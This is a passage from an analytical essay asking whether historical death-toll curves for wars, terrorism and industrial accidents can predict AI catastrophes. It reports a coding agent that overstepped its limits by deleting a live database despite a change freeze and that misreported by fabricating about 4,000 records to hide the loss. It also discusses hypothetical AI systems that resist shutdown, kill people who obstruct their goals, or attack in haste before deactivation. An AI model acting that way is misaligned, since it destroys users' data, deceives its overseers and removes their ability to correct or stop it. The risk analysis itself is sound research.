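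The shift therefore seems to have come from a change in how people were organised rather than from new weapons. More recently, Clauset and colleagues found that escalation plays a fundamental role in producing the largest wars. A technology that isn't a weapon could still make wars deadlier by speeding up escalation. This is one reason to doubt that past wars are a reliable guide to wars in which both sides rely on AI.

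### The shift after 1945

Other studies find that wars have become less deadly since the mid-twentieth century. In *Statistical sightings of better angels* (2020), Nygård, Hjort and Cunen used the same kind of data as Clauset, covering 95 interstate wars, but modelled the full range of death tolls instead of concentrating on the largest. They found that 1950 was the most likely date of a change. Nygård told the research magazine Apollon that wars after the Korean War have killed a quarter as many people as wars before it. Hjort added that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

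In an earlier analysis for the University of Oslo, Hjort looked only at the 51 largest wars and found the clearest break in 1965. The density exponent rose from 1.45 before that year to 1.93 after, which lowers the chance of a war becoming ten times deadlier from 35% to 12%. He calculated that a difference this big would arise by chance only 0.7% of the time if the date had been fixed in advance, but he had picked 1965 because the difference was greatest there. A more general test for a change at any date did not reject the hypothesis of no change, and a version he had tuned to detect such breaks gave a probability of 6%.

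Even if the break is real, only 14 of the 51 wars came after it, too few to tell us much about the worst wars. With 14 wars, the usual formula gives a survival exponent anywhere between about 0.5 and 1.5. About one in 50 wars of this kind would grow as large as the Second World War at the low end of that range, and one in 90,000 at the high end.

Much of the disagreement is about population. van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, finds no decline in the raw sizes of wars, but a likely decline from 1947 onwards after dividing by world population. Spagat and van Weezel had made the same adjustment for 574 wars, including civil wars. They took the share of wars before the end of 1945 that reached a given size and asked how surprising the later record would be if that share had stayed the same. Two of the 362 earlier wars killed at least 499 people per 100,000 in battle,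 and none of the 212 later ones did. The chance of that without any change is

(1 − 2/362)^212 ≈ 31%

Dividing the data at 1945 gave no significant result for any size of war, but dividing it at 1950 gave significant results for many sizes. The later date puts the Korean War and the last phase of the Chinese Civil War in the earlier, more violent period. The conclusion is fairly fragile because it depends on which period those two wars are placed in, although Nygård and colleagues also arrived at 1950 by a different method.

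Clauset points out that dividing deaths by world population makes war look less deadly almost automatically, because population has grown so much. A war that kills as many people as one did in 1950 now kills about a third as large a share of humanity. That share is the right measure for estimating extinction risk. But a lower share since 1950 is mostly evidence about wars that kill up to a few million people, and the weapons invented just before 1950 could kill far more.

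### Gunpowder, industrial weapons and the bomb

The history of weapons can be compared with the same record of wars. The table divides battle-death figures from Cederman and colleagues by rough estimates of world population when each war began.

| War | Began | Battle deaths | Per 100,000 people alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty Years' War | 1618 | 2.1 million | 380 |
| War of the Spanish Succession | 1701 | 1.3 million | 210 |
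| French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars | 1792 | 2.5 million | 260 |
| First World War | 1914 | 8.8 million | 460 |
| Second World War | 1939 | 26.5 million | 1,140 |
| Korean War | 1950 | 1.3 million | 50 |
| Vietnam War | 1965 | 1.9 million | 60 |

(Spagat and van Weezel use a lower count for the Second World War, which gives 781.)

Gunpowder did not obviously raise the worst death tolls. Cannon could break down walls that had protected cities for centuries, but early handguns were slow and inaccurate. Clare and Martin cite an estimate that the conquests of Genghis Khan, whose armies relied mainly on horses and bows, killed 9.5% of the people then alive. That is about three times the share killed in the Second World War, though the estimate includes civilians and the conquests took much longer. Armies with simple weapons could kill a large part of humanity when they had decades and met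 little effective resistance.

Industrial weapons are a better example of a hidden change. Rifles, machine guns and heavy artillery greatly increased the number of people one soldier could kill, and railways brought far more soldiers to the front. But the deadliest war on the major-power list between 1815 and 1914, the Russo-Turkish War of 1877, killed only 285,000 people in battle. A forecaster in 1913 who looked at the wars since Napoleon would have seen little sign of how deadly industrial weapons and mass armies could be together. The First World War began the next year and killed about 30 times as many people as the Russo-Turkish War. Weapons were only part of the reason, since the war was also fought by mass armies, which dated from the 1790s.

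Deaths rose much less than firepower. The share of the world's population killed in battle was only about a fifth higher in the First World War than in the Thirty Years' War, when armies fought with pikes and muskets.

Nuclear weapons increased the potential lethality of war far more than gunpowder or industry had, since a single bomb can destroy a city. Yet no war since 1945 has killed even a fifth as large a share of humanity in battle as the First World War did. Someone looking only at casualty figures might therefore conclude that nuclear weapons had made war safer.

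### What offsets deadlier weapons

New weapons may not make wars deadlier, because armies and governments respond to them. Cederman and colleagues cite the military historian Trevor Dupuy, who argued that nineteenth-century armies also became more mobile and spread out, which counteracted the effect of better guns. Trenches and armour also protect soldiers. More accurate weapons can also reduce killing. One reader of Clare and Martin's post argued that a weapon twice as accurate needs only an eighth of the explosive force to destroy the same target. Clauset doesn't know whether the wars of the 1800s would have been larger or smaller with today's technology.

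Dispersal protects soldiers much better than civilians, though, because a city can't spread out when a missile is on its way. Against nuclear weapons, people rely mostly on deterrence, which makes war less likely but no less deadly if it comes. If nuclear weapons made world wars five times rarer but ten times deadlier, expected deaths would double. If such wars had previously come every 50 years on average, they would now come every 250, and there would be a 73% chance of going 80 years without one. Those 80 years would look like proof that deterrence had made the world safer.

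The way wars grow might also limit how deadly they become. Clare and Martin discuss work by Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky, who compared the 13 deadliest international wars with the full list and found fewer enormous wars than a power law predicts. They suggest that the public puts more pressure on governments to stop as a war draws in more people, and that a war with too many armies and fronts becomes impossible to manage. Thirteen wars are too few to establish much about the shape of the distribution's tail. Both explanations are reasonable for a long conventional war, but neither process would do much to stop a nuclear exchange that lasts a few hours.

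Clare and Martin accept that technology probably limited wars in the past. Perhaps more than half of Paraguay's people died in the Paraguayan War of 1864 to 1870, but nobody could have continued that war until it threatened humanity. They think missiles, biological weapons and military AI have removed this limit, and they found no technological reason for an upper bound on the share of people a war could kill, "not at 5%, nor at 90%". On their account, nuclear arsenals raised the maximum possible death toll without adding a data point, as in the example of the 20 million limit.

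This is a good reason to distrust a curve that stops just above the Second World War, but it isn't evidence that the old curve continues to extinction. We can't infer how often a war would lead someone to use a weapon to kill everyone just because the weapon could do so, and Clare and Martin looked for technological limits rather than political or military ones.

How much nuclear weapons raised the maximum death toll depends mainly on nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked enough sunlight to ruin harvests. Researchers disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere for years. Clare and Martin report that forecasters on Metaculus gave a 45% chance of more than 4 billion deaths if a war involved at least 1,000 nuclear detonations, but only a 2% chance of extinction. Clare and Martin thought the 45% seemed too high and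 noted that few people had made forecasts. They also cite a report in which the charity Founders Pledge doubts that nuclear winter would cause extinction but doesn't rule it out.

Even if the 45% estimate is five times too high, such a war would still have a 9% chance of killing half of humanity, about 17 times the share killed in the Second World War. The dispute matters a great deal for the risk of extinction, but nearly everyone in it could agree that the worst possible war is now deadlier than anything in the record.

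### Risk per year, per doubling or per invention

Clauset, Grilo and Steinhardt all measure risk per year. But if catastrophes come from new technology, risk may build up with technological progress instead of with time. The difference could matter a great deal if AI makes progress much faster, though it hardly matters while progress is steady.

Clauset estimates a 43% chance per century of another war as deadly as the Second World War. On standard estimates, world output doubled about six times between 1823 and 2003, so the same rate is about 16% per doubling. If output doubles once in the next 25 years, the chance of such a war in that period is 13% if risk depends on time and 16% if it depends on output growth. If AI makes output double ten times in those 25 years, the first figure stays at 13% but the second rises to 82%.

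In a rough test, a fixed risk per year fits the frequency of large wars better than a fixed risk per doubling of world output. Output doubled slightly less than three times from 1823 to 1939 and slightly more than three times from 1940 to 2003. If large wars came at a fixed rate per doubling, about 13 of Clauset's 24 should have begun in the later period. Only five did, and the chance of a number that low would be about one in a thousand. A fixed rate per year would put eight or nine in the later period, which is also too many but much closer.

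The maximum death toll of a war depends on technology. It rose in the 1940s because physicists and engineers built nuclear weapons, and it would not have risen without a new invention, however many years passed. A sensible forecast might therefore use elapsed time to estimate how often wars begin and technology to estimate how deadly they can get. But elapsed time may have predicted frequency well only because institutions had time to adapt. If AI produces a century's worth of inventions in a decade, governments will have only that decade to develop new forms of defence and deterrence, though AI might speed up that work too.

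A forecaster can also count inventions directly, as Freitas-Groff did when he estimated a 5% extinction risk for the next broad category of invention. The risk from AI then depends on how many such categories it counts as, not on how fast it arrives. If AI is one new category, the estimate is 5%. If it leads to ten, his method gives about a 31% chance that at least one of them causes extinction.

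## Whether deliberate harm follows the historical pattern

New weapons may have raised the number of people an attacker could kill, but hardly any of the people who caused the recorded deaths were trying to kill as many as possible. Rulers went to war for territory or to defeat an enemy. Terrorists mostly want attention, and Fish (2023) observes in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* that they target a limited number of people to frighten millions. Pathogens have no intentions, and natural selection often works against the deadliest ones because a host who dies quickly infects fewer others.

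An optimising adversary is an agent that searches among possible actions for those that do the most harm, or that best serve a goal requiring harm. The argument that past death tolls are a poor guide to such an agent goes like this:

1. Past death tolls come mostly from people who wanted something other than deaths, or from causes that wanted nothing.
2. An optimising adversary would choose its actions by their results, so those results would not be a random sample of outcomes like the ones on record.
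3. The record therefore understates what such an agent could do.

Genocide is an exception to the first premise. The Nazis wanted to kill as many Jews as they could, and they murdered about two thirds of those in Europe, a far larger share of a population than most wars kill. This supports the conclusion, since it shows what people can do when their aim is to kill. But a population can also lose most of its people without anyone intending to kill them. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) note in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* that the Western Abenaki of North America lost 98% of their population after European diseases reached them.

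### The best of a hundred options

Suppose the death tolls of all possible attacks follow a power law with a survival exponent of 1, so the chance that an attack kills at least x times the minimum is 1/x. An attacker who picks one at random has a median toll of twice the minimum. Now suppose the attacker can foresee the results of 100 possible attacks and picks the deadliest. The chance that all 100 fall below x is (1 − 1/x)^100. Setting this to one half gives the median:

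x = 1 / (1 − 0.5^(1/100)) ≈ 145

Choosing well has made the typical attack about 72 times deadlier without any new weapon, but the increase depends heavily on the tail of the distribution. In the table, the thin tail is an exponential curve with the same median as the power law with exponent 1.

| Tail | Median of one random option | Median of the deadliest of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, survival exponent 0.6 | 3.2 times the minimum | 4,000 times |
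| Power law, survival exponent 1 | 2 times | 145 times |
| Power law, survival exponent 2 | 1.4 times | 12 times |
| Thin (exponential) | 2 times | 8 times |

Foresight matters just as much. If the attacker can't tell which of the 100 options are deadlier, the median stays at 2. If the attacker can identify the ten deadliest but has to guess among those, the median is roughly 20. Real attackers are also subject to the optimiser's curse, so the plan they choose will usually turn out less deadly than it looked.

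This argument can also raise a low estimate only by a limited amount, because searching 100 options makes any given death toll at most 100 times more likely. Braumoeller's power law gives a war a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people, so the worst of 100 such wars would have about a 3% chance of doing so. Grilo's median of one in 16 trillion a year would rise only to one in 160 billion. Raising the original median to 1% a year would take a search through about 160 billion independent options.

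This limit would not apply to an agent that could invent kinds of attack unlike any in the record, because its options would no longer come from the same distribution. That possibility is more frightening, but we couldn't use the historical curve to estimate how much worse the harm would be.

### How rare it is to want everyone dead

In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) asks who would press a button that destroyed humanity. Such a person would have to want everyone else dead and be willing to die. This excludes governments and nearly all political terrorists. Even suicide bombers usually die for a group they hope will survive.

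In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people would like to exterminate the rest. But an individual would find this much harder than a group would. A group needs a shared belief that justifies extermination, and few beliefs do. Some cults and religious extremists think the world must be destroyed so that a better one can replace it, and some radical environmentalists regard humanity as a disease. A strict form of utilitarianism concerned only with reducing suffering could also justify ending human life, though Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted it.

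Even groups like these often want survivors. RISE, a radical environmental group, hoped to repopulate the Earth with a small, enlightened group of its own. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, sought biological weapons to cause extinction. Thorstad says the research record clearly shows that this is false. Kallenborn and Ackerman's account fits his view better, since they describe the cult's leader as wanting to start an apocalyptic war and emerge from it as a new Christ.

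If hardly anyone has tried to kill everyone, we can't learn much from the historical record about how often such attempts would succeed. The record may not provide much warning either, because a person who wants humanity gone has little reason to carry out an attack that would kill only a few thousand. Smaller attacks need not come before a large one.

### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

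The danger from rare motives depends on whether the people who have them can act on them. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled this for biological attacks. In their model, an attacker must complete several independent steps between forming the intention and causing harm. The chance of completing each step rises with the attacker's power along an S-shaped curve. Power follows a power law, so weak actors greatly outnumber strong ones. They found that if an attack happened, the perpetrator would probably be highly powerful. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

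A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing any step, and 10 powerful ones each have a 90% chance. If an attack takes five steps, the expected number of successes is 0.1 for weak actors and 5.9 for powerful ones, so powerful actors account for 98% of expected successes. If it takes two steps, the expected numbers are 100 and 8, and weak actors account for more than 90%. Removing steps, as AI assistance might, therefore changes who the likely attacker is as well as how many attacks succeed.

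When the steps are unequal, the hardest one matters most. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step in developing a dangerous new organism is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the ones before it. Only a well-resourced group that was deliberately trying to do harm could pass it. (Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says consider weak actors the main danger. Their own summary says so only for attacks with few steps.)

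Montague's reason is that how an organism spreads depends mostly on its environment, and intelligence can't make up for missing data about that environment, just as no mathematician can solve Y = X + 7 without knowing either value. If that is right, even a very capable AI would often be unable to tell which of its 100 options was the deadliest. The size of the gap is Montague's judgement, since he says there are no empirical data on these capabilities. But his general point is good and probably applies to war too, where the outcome depends on how millions of people react.

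A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, reaches a different conclusion about who is dangerous. Leaving aside AI systems that act on their own, it attributes 65–95% of the risk to terrorists and other non-state actors, 5–25% to government weapons programmes and 1–10% to accidents by well-meaning scientists. The author admits that these numbers rest on "vibes and heuristics", but agrees with Montague that killing a large share of humanity would almost certainly take malice. Scientists who study dangerous pathogens mostly try to imitate nature, whereas an attacker would try to make many traits harmful at once. This reasoning applies the argument's second premise to biology.

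### Attackers who respond to the risk assessment

American security analysts argued over a similar problem in the years after the attacks of September 2001. The Department of Homeland Security had used probabilistic risk assessment, a method engineers developed for nuclear reactors, to estimate the risk from 28 biological agents. Experts estimated how likely terrorists were to make each choice, and the model treated those choices as random events.

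In 2008, a National Research Council committee advised the department to fix the assessment before basing decisions on it. The committee found mathematical mistakes, but it objected more fundamentally that the probabilities were based on past events, while terrorists look for weaknesses in current defences. It wanted analysts to work out terrorists' likely choices from their goals. It also thought that a first attack would change every assumption in the model, so the analysis would not apply to a second.

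Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, used invented examples to show how badly such estimates can fail. Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can respond to an estimate in a way that makes it wrong. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker sees the ranking. If he avoids the top two because he expects strong defences there, and the bottom two because they would probably fail, he will choose the third, which the experts thought less likely than the top two.

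In another example, past success rates are accurate but still misleading:

| | Attack type A | Attack type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 succeeded (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 succeeded (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeeded (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11%) |

Type B is easier for both groups, and it looks harder in the bottom row only because the elite attackers rarely used it. A defender who sees only that row would strengthen the defences against type A. If that drove attackers from A to B, each group's success rate would roughly double.

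In Brown and Cox's most useful example for judging AI, an attacker chooses between two plans with different targets. Plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it worked. An attacker who knows only this picks B and succeeds 60% of the time. If he can do research and find out in advance whether B will work, he switches to A whenever it won't, and his success rate rises to 72%. Against this attacker, the defender should divide the available protection between the two targets, which saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for protecting only B.

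If the attacker can check both plans, he gives up whenever neither would work. Brown and Cox call this the lowest risk for the defender, because an attack is no longer certain. That seems wrong on their own numbers. The attacker now tries only 72% of the time, but every attempt succeeds, so more people die than when he can't do any research. Someone who counted only attempts would think the danger had fallen.

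Ezell and colleagues, whom Brown and Cox were answering, saw no fundamental difference between a terrorist and a natural hazard, because any probability depends on what the analyst knows. They have a point, since a chess player can give sensible odds on an opponent's next move. Brown and Cox's examples also mostly concern which target an attacker will choose, which a casualty curve doesn't predict. Past generals and terrorists looked for weak points and changed their plans too, yet the overall distribution of deaths was fairly regular. So AI's adapting is not enough reason to discard the curve. It would have to adapt much better than those people did, or aim to kill more people.

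### Defences and failures

Ambitious attackers have mostly failed. Kallenborn and Ackerman find that groups that wanted to destroy humanity have had ambitions far beyond their abilities, and they consider the chance that terrorists will succeed "extremely low" in the near to medium term. Aum Shinrikyo had several thousand members, some with advanced skills in chemistry and biology, and killed 22 people in all its attacks. The Soviet Union employed 9,000 scientists on biological weapons. Thorstad quotes an expert who concluded that, as far as outsiders know, their 20 years of work never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle.

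Thorstad reports that Jefferson and colleagues, in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014), call it a "myth" that terrorists want biological weapons in order to kill huge numbers of people, and expect any real attack to use crude methods and kill far fewer than the scenarios suggest. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* instead attributes the poor record of bioterrorism mostly to limited technology, which could change.

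These failures are good evidence about what people could do with the tools they had, but weaker evidence about each attempt's chance of success, because there have been so few attempts. For example, if each serious attempt had a 45% chance of working, five attempts would still have a 5% chance of all failing. A more capable agent might also avoid the mistakes that stopped earlier groups.

Defenders can also search for the deadliest options. In the example of 100 options with a survival exponent of 1, suppose defenders block 90 at random. The deadliest of the remaining ten has a median toll of about 15 times the minimum, down from 145. If defenders can instead identify the ten deadliest and block only those, the median falls to about 9 times the minimum. Foresight therefore helps defenders as much as attackers, at least where both can see the same options. Brown and Cox's attacker was dangerous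 because he knew something that the defender didn't. Brown and Cox recommend putting less effort into guessing where an attack will come and more into making power grids and other systems able to survive one.

Some dangerous attacks would look minor in a record of death tolls. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe attacks that sabotage the world's protection against another threat, or create a crisis that distracts governments from it. Such attacks require far less capability than killing everyone directly, but they lead to extinction only if the other threat then arrives.

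### From past biological attacks to extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie went ahead and extended the curve anyway. For terrorism with biological and chemical weapons, they took a survival exponent of 0.5 from earlier research and assumed one attack a year. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is then

5,000,000,000^(−0.5) ≈ 0.000014

They assumed that 10% of attacks this large would eventually lead to extinction, for example because society broke down. This gave an extinction risk of 1.4 in a million a year, or about 1 in 9,000 over the 77 years to 2100. They made a similar estimate for war, using a survival exponent of 0.41 and a new war every two years. They assumed that biological weapons would be responsible for the deaths in 10% of wars that killed more than 5 billion people, and that 10% of those wars would end in extinction, which gave a risk of 0.5 in a million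 a year.

Both calculations start the curve at a single death. This makes the answer for terrorism too high, because the calculation then requires a deadly attack every year. One of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's sources lists 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014, and only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone. Counting only deadly attacks would cut the estimate to about 1 in 400,000 by 2100. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also give Aum Shinrikyo's attacks as an example of more than 1,000 casualties. The cult injured thousands but killed few, so the exponent may describe injuries as well as deaths.

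For war, the same choice makes the estimate too low. The usual list of wars includes only those with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and starting the curve there would raise the estimate 17-fold. With both corrections, war would be by far the larger danger.

The 10% chance of extinction after 5 billion deaths is a guess, since nobody has data on what happens to the survivors of such an event. The final answer is proportional to this guess.

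Thorstad objects that Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer little credible support for their estimates. He adds that even the most favorable published power-law estimate is orders of magnitude below Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. Ord's figure is about 300 times the original 1 in 9,000. This is a stronger objection to Ord than to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who call their extrapolation "naive" and offer it only as a rough order of magnitude. They consider it conservative because past attacks don't reflect what they see as the main source of future risk, technology that lets many more people build advanced weapons.

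That is a reasonable belief, but it means the risk estimate depends little on the power law. If the danger comes mainly from a new kind of attacker with new tools, the frequency of small attacks by the old kind is nearly irrelevant.

### An AI that wants deaths and an AI that wants something else

Torres thinks a superintelligence is more likely to destroy humanity because people are in the way of its goals than because it is malevolent, although someone might build a malevolent one on purpose. Almost any goal could have this effect. An AI with the goal of making paperclips would need raw materials, including those in human bodies, and would have reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

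The best-of-100 calculation applies directly to the malevolent AI, because that AI ranks its options by how many people they kill. The other AI ranks its options by how well they serve its goal. If an option's death toll were unrelated to how well it served that goal, the death toll of the AI's choice would be a random draw, with a median of 2 instead of 145. In practice the two would be somewhat related, since killing people stops them from resisting. But an AI that only needs people to stop resisting might find it easier to deceive or disarm them, and most conquerors have killed far fewer people once the other side surrendered.

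However, conquerors also wanted subjects who would work and pay taxes. An AI that had no use for people would lack that reason to spare them. Some goals would also give an AI a reason to leave no survivors. Torres gives the example of an AI that is supposed to eliminate human sadness and does so by killing everyone.

Many of the constraints that make human attackers rare would not apply to either kind of AI. An AI that could keep itself running without people could want everyone dead without being suicidal. If it could also make copies of itself that shared its goals, it would not have to recruit followers to an unpopular ideology.

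An AI might also wait until its chance of success was close to 100%, like the most patient attackers that Brown and Cox describe. But one participant in the discussion under *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* points out that an AI might be in a hurry, because its developers could deactivate it within a year. It might then attack while its chances were still fairly low, and a failed attempt would give people a warning they wouldn't get from a patient AI.

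## Whether industrial and nuclear accidents predict AI accidents

An AI disaster could happen without an adversary. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a company's live database despite instructions to freeze all changes, then made up about 4,000 records to hide the loss. Industrial accidents look like a better match for this kind of failure than wars or terrorist attacks.

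Chemical and nuclear plants are complex systems in which one fault can set off others. Nobody intends harm, but operators can make a problem worse by misreading it. These plants also have many near misses. French nuclear operators report about 12,000 events a year and class 600 to 800 as significant for safety (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*). Forecasters can therefore study how small failures grow into large ones, which they can't do for AI catastrophes because there haven't been any.

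### Nuclear accidents by cost

Engineers usually estimate a reactor's risk by listing the ways it could fail and assigning a probability and a cost to each. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, instead fitted curves to data on past accidents. They collected 174 accidents since 1946 that had killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of damage. They measured severity by cost in 2013 dollars, including clean-up, evacuation and fines, and added $6 million for each death.

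Nuclear accidents costing at least $20 million became rarer after the 1970s, and the rate seems to have settled at about one a year across the world's reactors. The distribution of costs changed around 1980, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The median cost fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail became much heavier. The survival exponent since then is about 0.55, so an accident that reaches a given cost has about a 28% chance of reaching at least ten times that cost. The equivalent chance for battle deaths in wars is about 25%.

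Wheatley and his co-authors suggest that better safety systems prevented moderate accidents but not the occasional huge one. If so, a developer who fixes the most common AI failures could have a good safety record but still face a dangerous tail of rare, huge failures. But the evidence is thin. Plants may have begun to report more small accidents, which would also lower the median. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, found the same tail in each of five periods between 1957 and 2011. Three years later, Sornette and his new colleagues used more data and concluded that the tail had changed.

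Many nuclear specialists reject the whole approach. Some say every reactor is different, so no common accident rate applies. Others point out that the industry learns from each accident. After a fire at Windscale in England in 1957, for example, designers adopted the principle of using several barriers against radioactive releases, so later accidents happened in a different kind of plant. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers successfully price the risks of people and firms that also learn.

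The data partly support both sides. Accidents became much less frequent after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, as one would expect if the industry learns. However, the costs of accidents since 1990 seem to follow the same distribution as those in the 1980s. The comparison covers only 59 accidents, so it could easily have missed a moderate change.

### Deaths, dollars or radiation

Which nuclear accident was worst depends on the measure. The table gives radiation magnitude on a logarithmic scale, so an increase of one point means ten times as much radiation.

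| Accident | Early deaths | Cost, 2015 estimate | Cost, 2016 estimate | Radiation magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 | $32 billion | $259 billion | 8.0 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None | $2.8 billion | $11 billion | 7.9 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 573, from the evacuation | $166 billion | $166 billion | 7.5 |
| Tsuruga, Japan, 1995 | None | $15.5 billion | $15.5 billion | Unknown |

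Fukushima ranks first by early deaths and Chernobyl by radiation. Which of the two ranks first by cost depends on the year of the estimate. Three Mile Island ranks second by radiation, though it killed nobody at the time. In the 2015 data, it cost almost the same as a 1955 accident at Sellafield in England but released about 20 billion times as much radiation.

The 2016 costs are the researchers' revised figures, as listed in *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* (Hakner, 2016). The researchers had raised their estimate of Chernobyl's cost eightfold in about a year. In the final version of their study, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) report that Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 accidents. Any curve fitted to these data therefore depends heavily on two rough numbers.

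Other industries have had far deadlier accidents. Toxic gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 3,800 people in 1984. The Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre that keeps a database of energy accidents, counts 26,000 deaths from the collapse of the Banqiao dam in China in 1975. Estimates that include deaths from the famine and disease that followed are several times higher. At $6 million per death, the institute's count comes to $156 billion, slightly less than the cost of Fukushima. Evacuation deaths make up only about 2% of that cost.

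Deaths are the relevant measure for extinction risk, and by that measure industrial accidents fall much further short of extinction than wars do. Killing everyone alive in 1975 would have taken about 150,000 times as many deaths as the lower count for the Banqiao dam failure. If deaths from dam failures had the same power-law exponent as the costs of nuclear accidents, a failure at least as deadly as Banqiao would have roughly a one in 700 chance of killing everyone, which is absurd because no reservoir holds enough water to do that.

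### What stops an accident from growing

The size of an industrial accident depends on what the site contains. The Bhopal plant had a limited stock of poison, a reactor has a fixed amount of fuel, and a reservoir can release only the water behind the dam. Distance also protects people, because gas and fallout thin out as they spread and a flood mostly follows a valley.

Knowing that a limit exists doesn't tell a forecaster where it is. Wheatley and colleagues found no sign that accident costs had reached a maximum. New York and Zurich are both fairly close to nuclear plants, and they estimate that making such a city uninhabitable could cost tens of trillions of dollars. That would be roughly a hundred times the cost of Fukushima. If Fukushima is the worst possible accident, their power law gives an average cost of $1.4 billion per accident. If the worst possible accident costs a hundred times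 as much, the average is $11 billion. (They report higher averages for this curve, apparently because their table swaps the labels of two models.)

Some accidents may also be larger than the curve predicts. Most radiation releases in the data follow a power law over about three orders of magnitude, but Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and a 1957 accident at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union are all well above it. Their magnitudes are between 7 and 8, while the next largest in the list of costly accidents is 5.2. The researchers call such events "dragon-kings", meaning that a separate process made them larger than the rest of the distribution would predict. They suspect that in these accidents the process was a failure that ran out of control.

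A gap like this would arise by chance about 4% of the time, but the test used only 15 releases. For cost, the figure was about 10%. The revision for Chernobyl strengthens the case somewhat. The power law predicts 0.4 accidents as costly as Fukushima among the 59 since 1980, but there were two, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time. Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, also found a separate group of extreme events in a large database of accident precursors. However, Sornette helped develop the idea of dragon-kings, so confirmation by an unconnected team would be stronger evidence.

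Few serious radiation releases stopped halfway, and this gap is an example of the all-or-nothing pattern that Dickens expects from AI. But even a runaway reactor can't release more radioactive material than it contains, and Dickens's argument requires an AI with no such limit.

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes a mathematical model in which an AI system causes no loss until some quantity, such as its computing power, crosses a threshold. Losses then jump, and Perrier derives a loss distribution with a tail close to a power law. In the main example, however, the tail is that heavy only if the quantity itself has a heavy-tailed distribution. Perrier assumes that it does and gives no data on whether this is true of real AI systems.

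### One flaw in many copies

Unlike an industrial or nuclear accident, a software failure isn't tied to one site, so distance may not limit the damage. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world, and Trout and colleagues put the American losses at tens of billions of dollars.

Some physical limits remain when software is copied, since an AI that runs a chemical plant can release only the chemicals in that plant. But plants that use copies of the same AI could all fail together. Suppose 1,000 plants each have a one in 1,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 100 people. If they fail independently, there will be about one accident a year, and the chance of ten or more in the same year is about one in nine million. If instead all of them use the same AI and a single flaw causes every accident, there are no accidents in 999 years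 out of 1,000, and in the other year 1,000 accidents kill 100,000 people.

Both cases average 100 deaths a year. With independent failures, 20 years of records would probably include about 20 accidents, enough for a good estimate of the risk. With one shared flaw, there is a 98% chance that 20 years would pass without a single death.

Wheatley and colleagues assumed that nuclear accidents happen independently of each other. That is reasonable for reactors hundreds of miles apart, although at Fukushima a single tsunami led to three meltdowns, which they count as one accident. The assumption is much worse for AI because, according to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Criminals can fool human employees too, but a single model update could give many AI deployments the same weakness on the same day.

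The example of 1,000 plants is extreme, because copies of a model receive different inputs and companies add their own safeguards. Shared software can also be easier to fix, since a developer can correct every copy it controls. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares self-driving cars with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. After one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company stopped testing within nine days. No company could withdraw the deepfake tools, because people had already made thousands of copies. By the paper's measure, the risk from deepfakes rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data.

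The ability to switch software off may be the most important limit on the harm a software accident can do. People no longer have that ability after a loss of control, so accidents they managed to stop are a poor guide to what a loss of control would do.

### What the AI record counts

The AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile mostly from news stories, held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Freitas-Groff had found too few deaths in such records to fit a useful curve, and severity ratings are not much help either. Abraham and colleagues examined 75 incidents involving self-driving cars and similar systems between 2014 and early 2025. The ratings they used classed 72 of them (96%) as "negligible" or "minor" and none as "severe".

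The 96% figure is almost no evidence of how badly the incidents hurt people, because the ratings appear to measure effects on national security or society rather than injuries. The 75 incidents include a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 and the death caused by Uber's car, and neither counts as severe. Two of the three incidents that rank above minor are a problem with the navigation app Waze during a wildfire and allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. In the third, a self-driving car from the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian.

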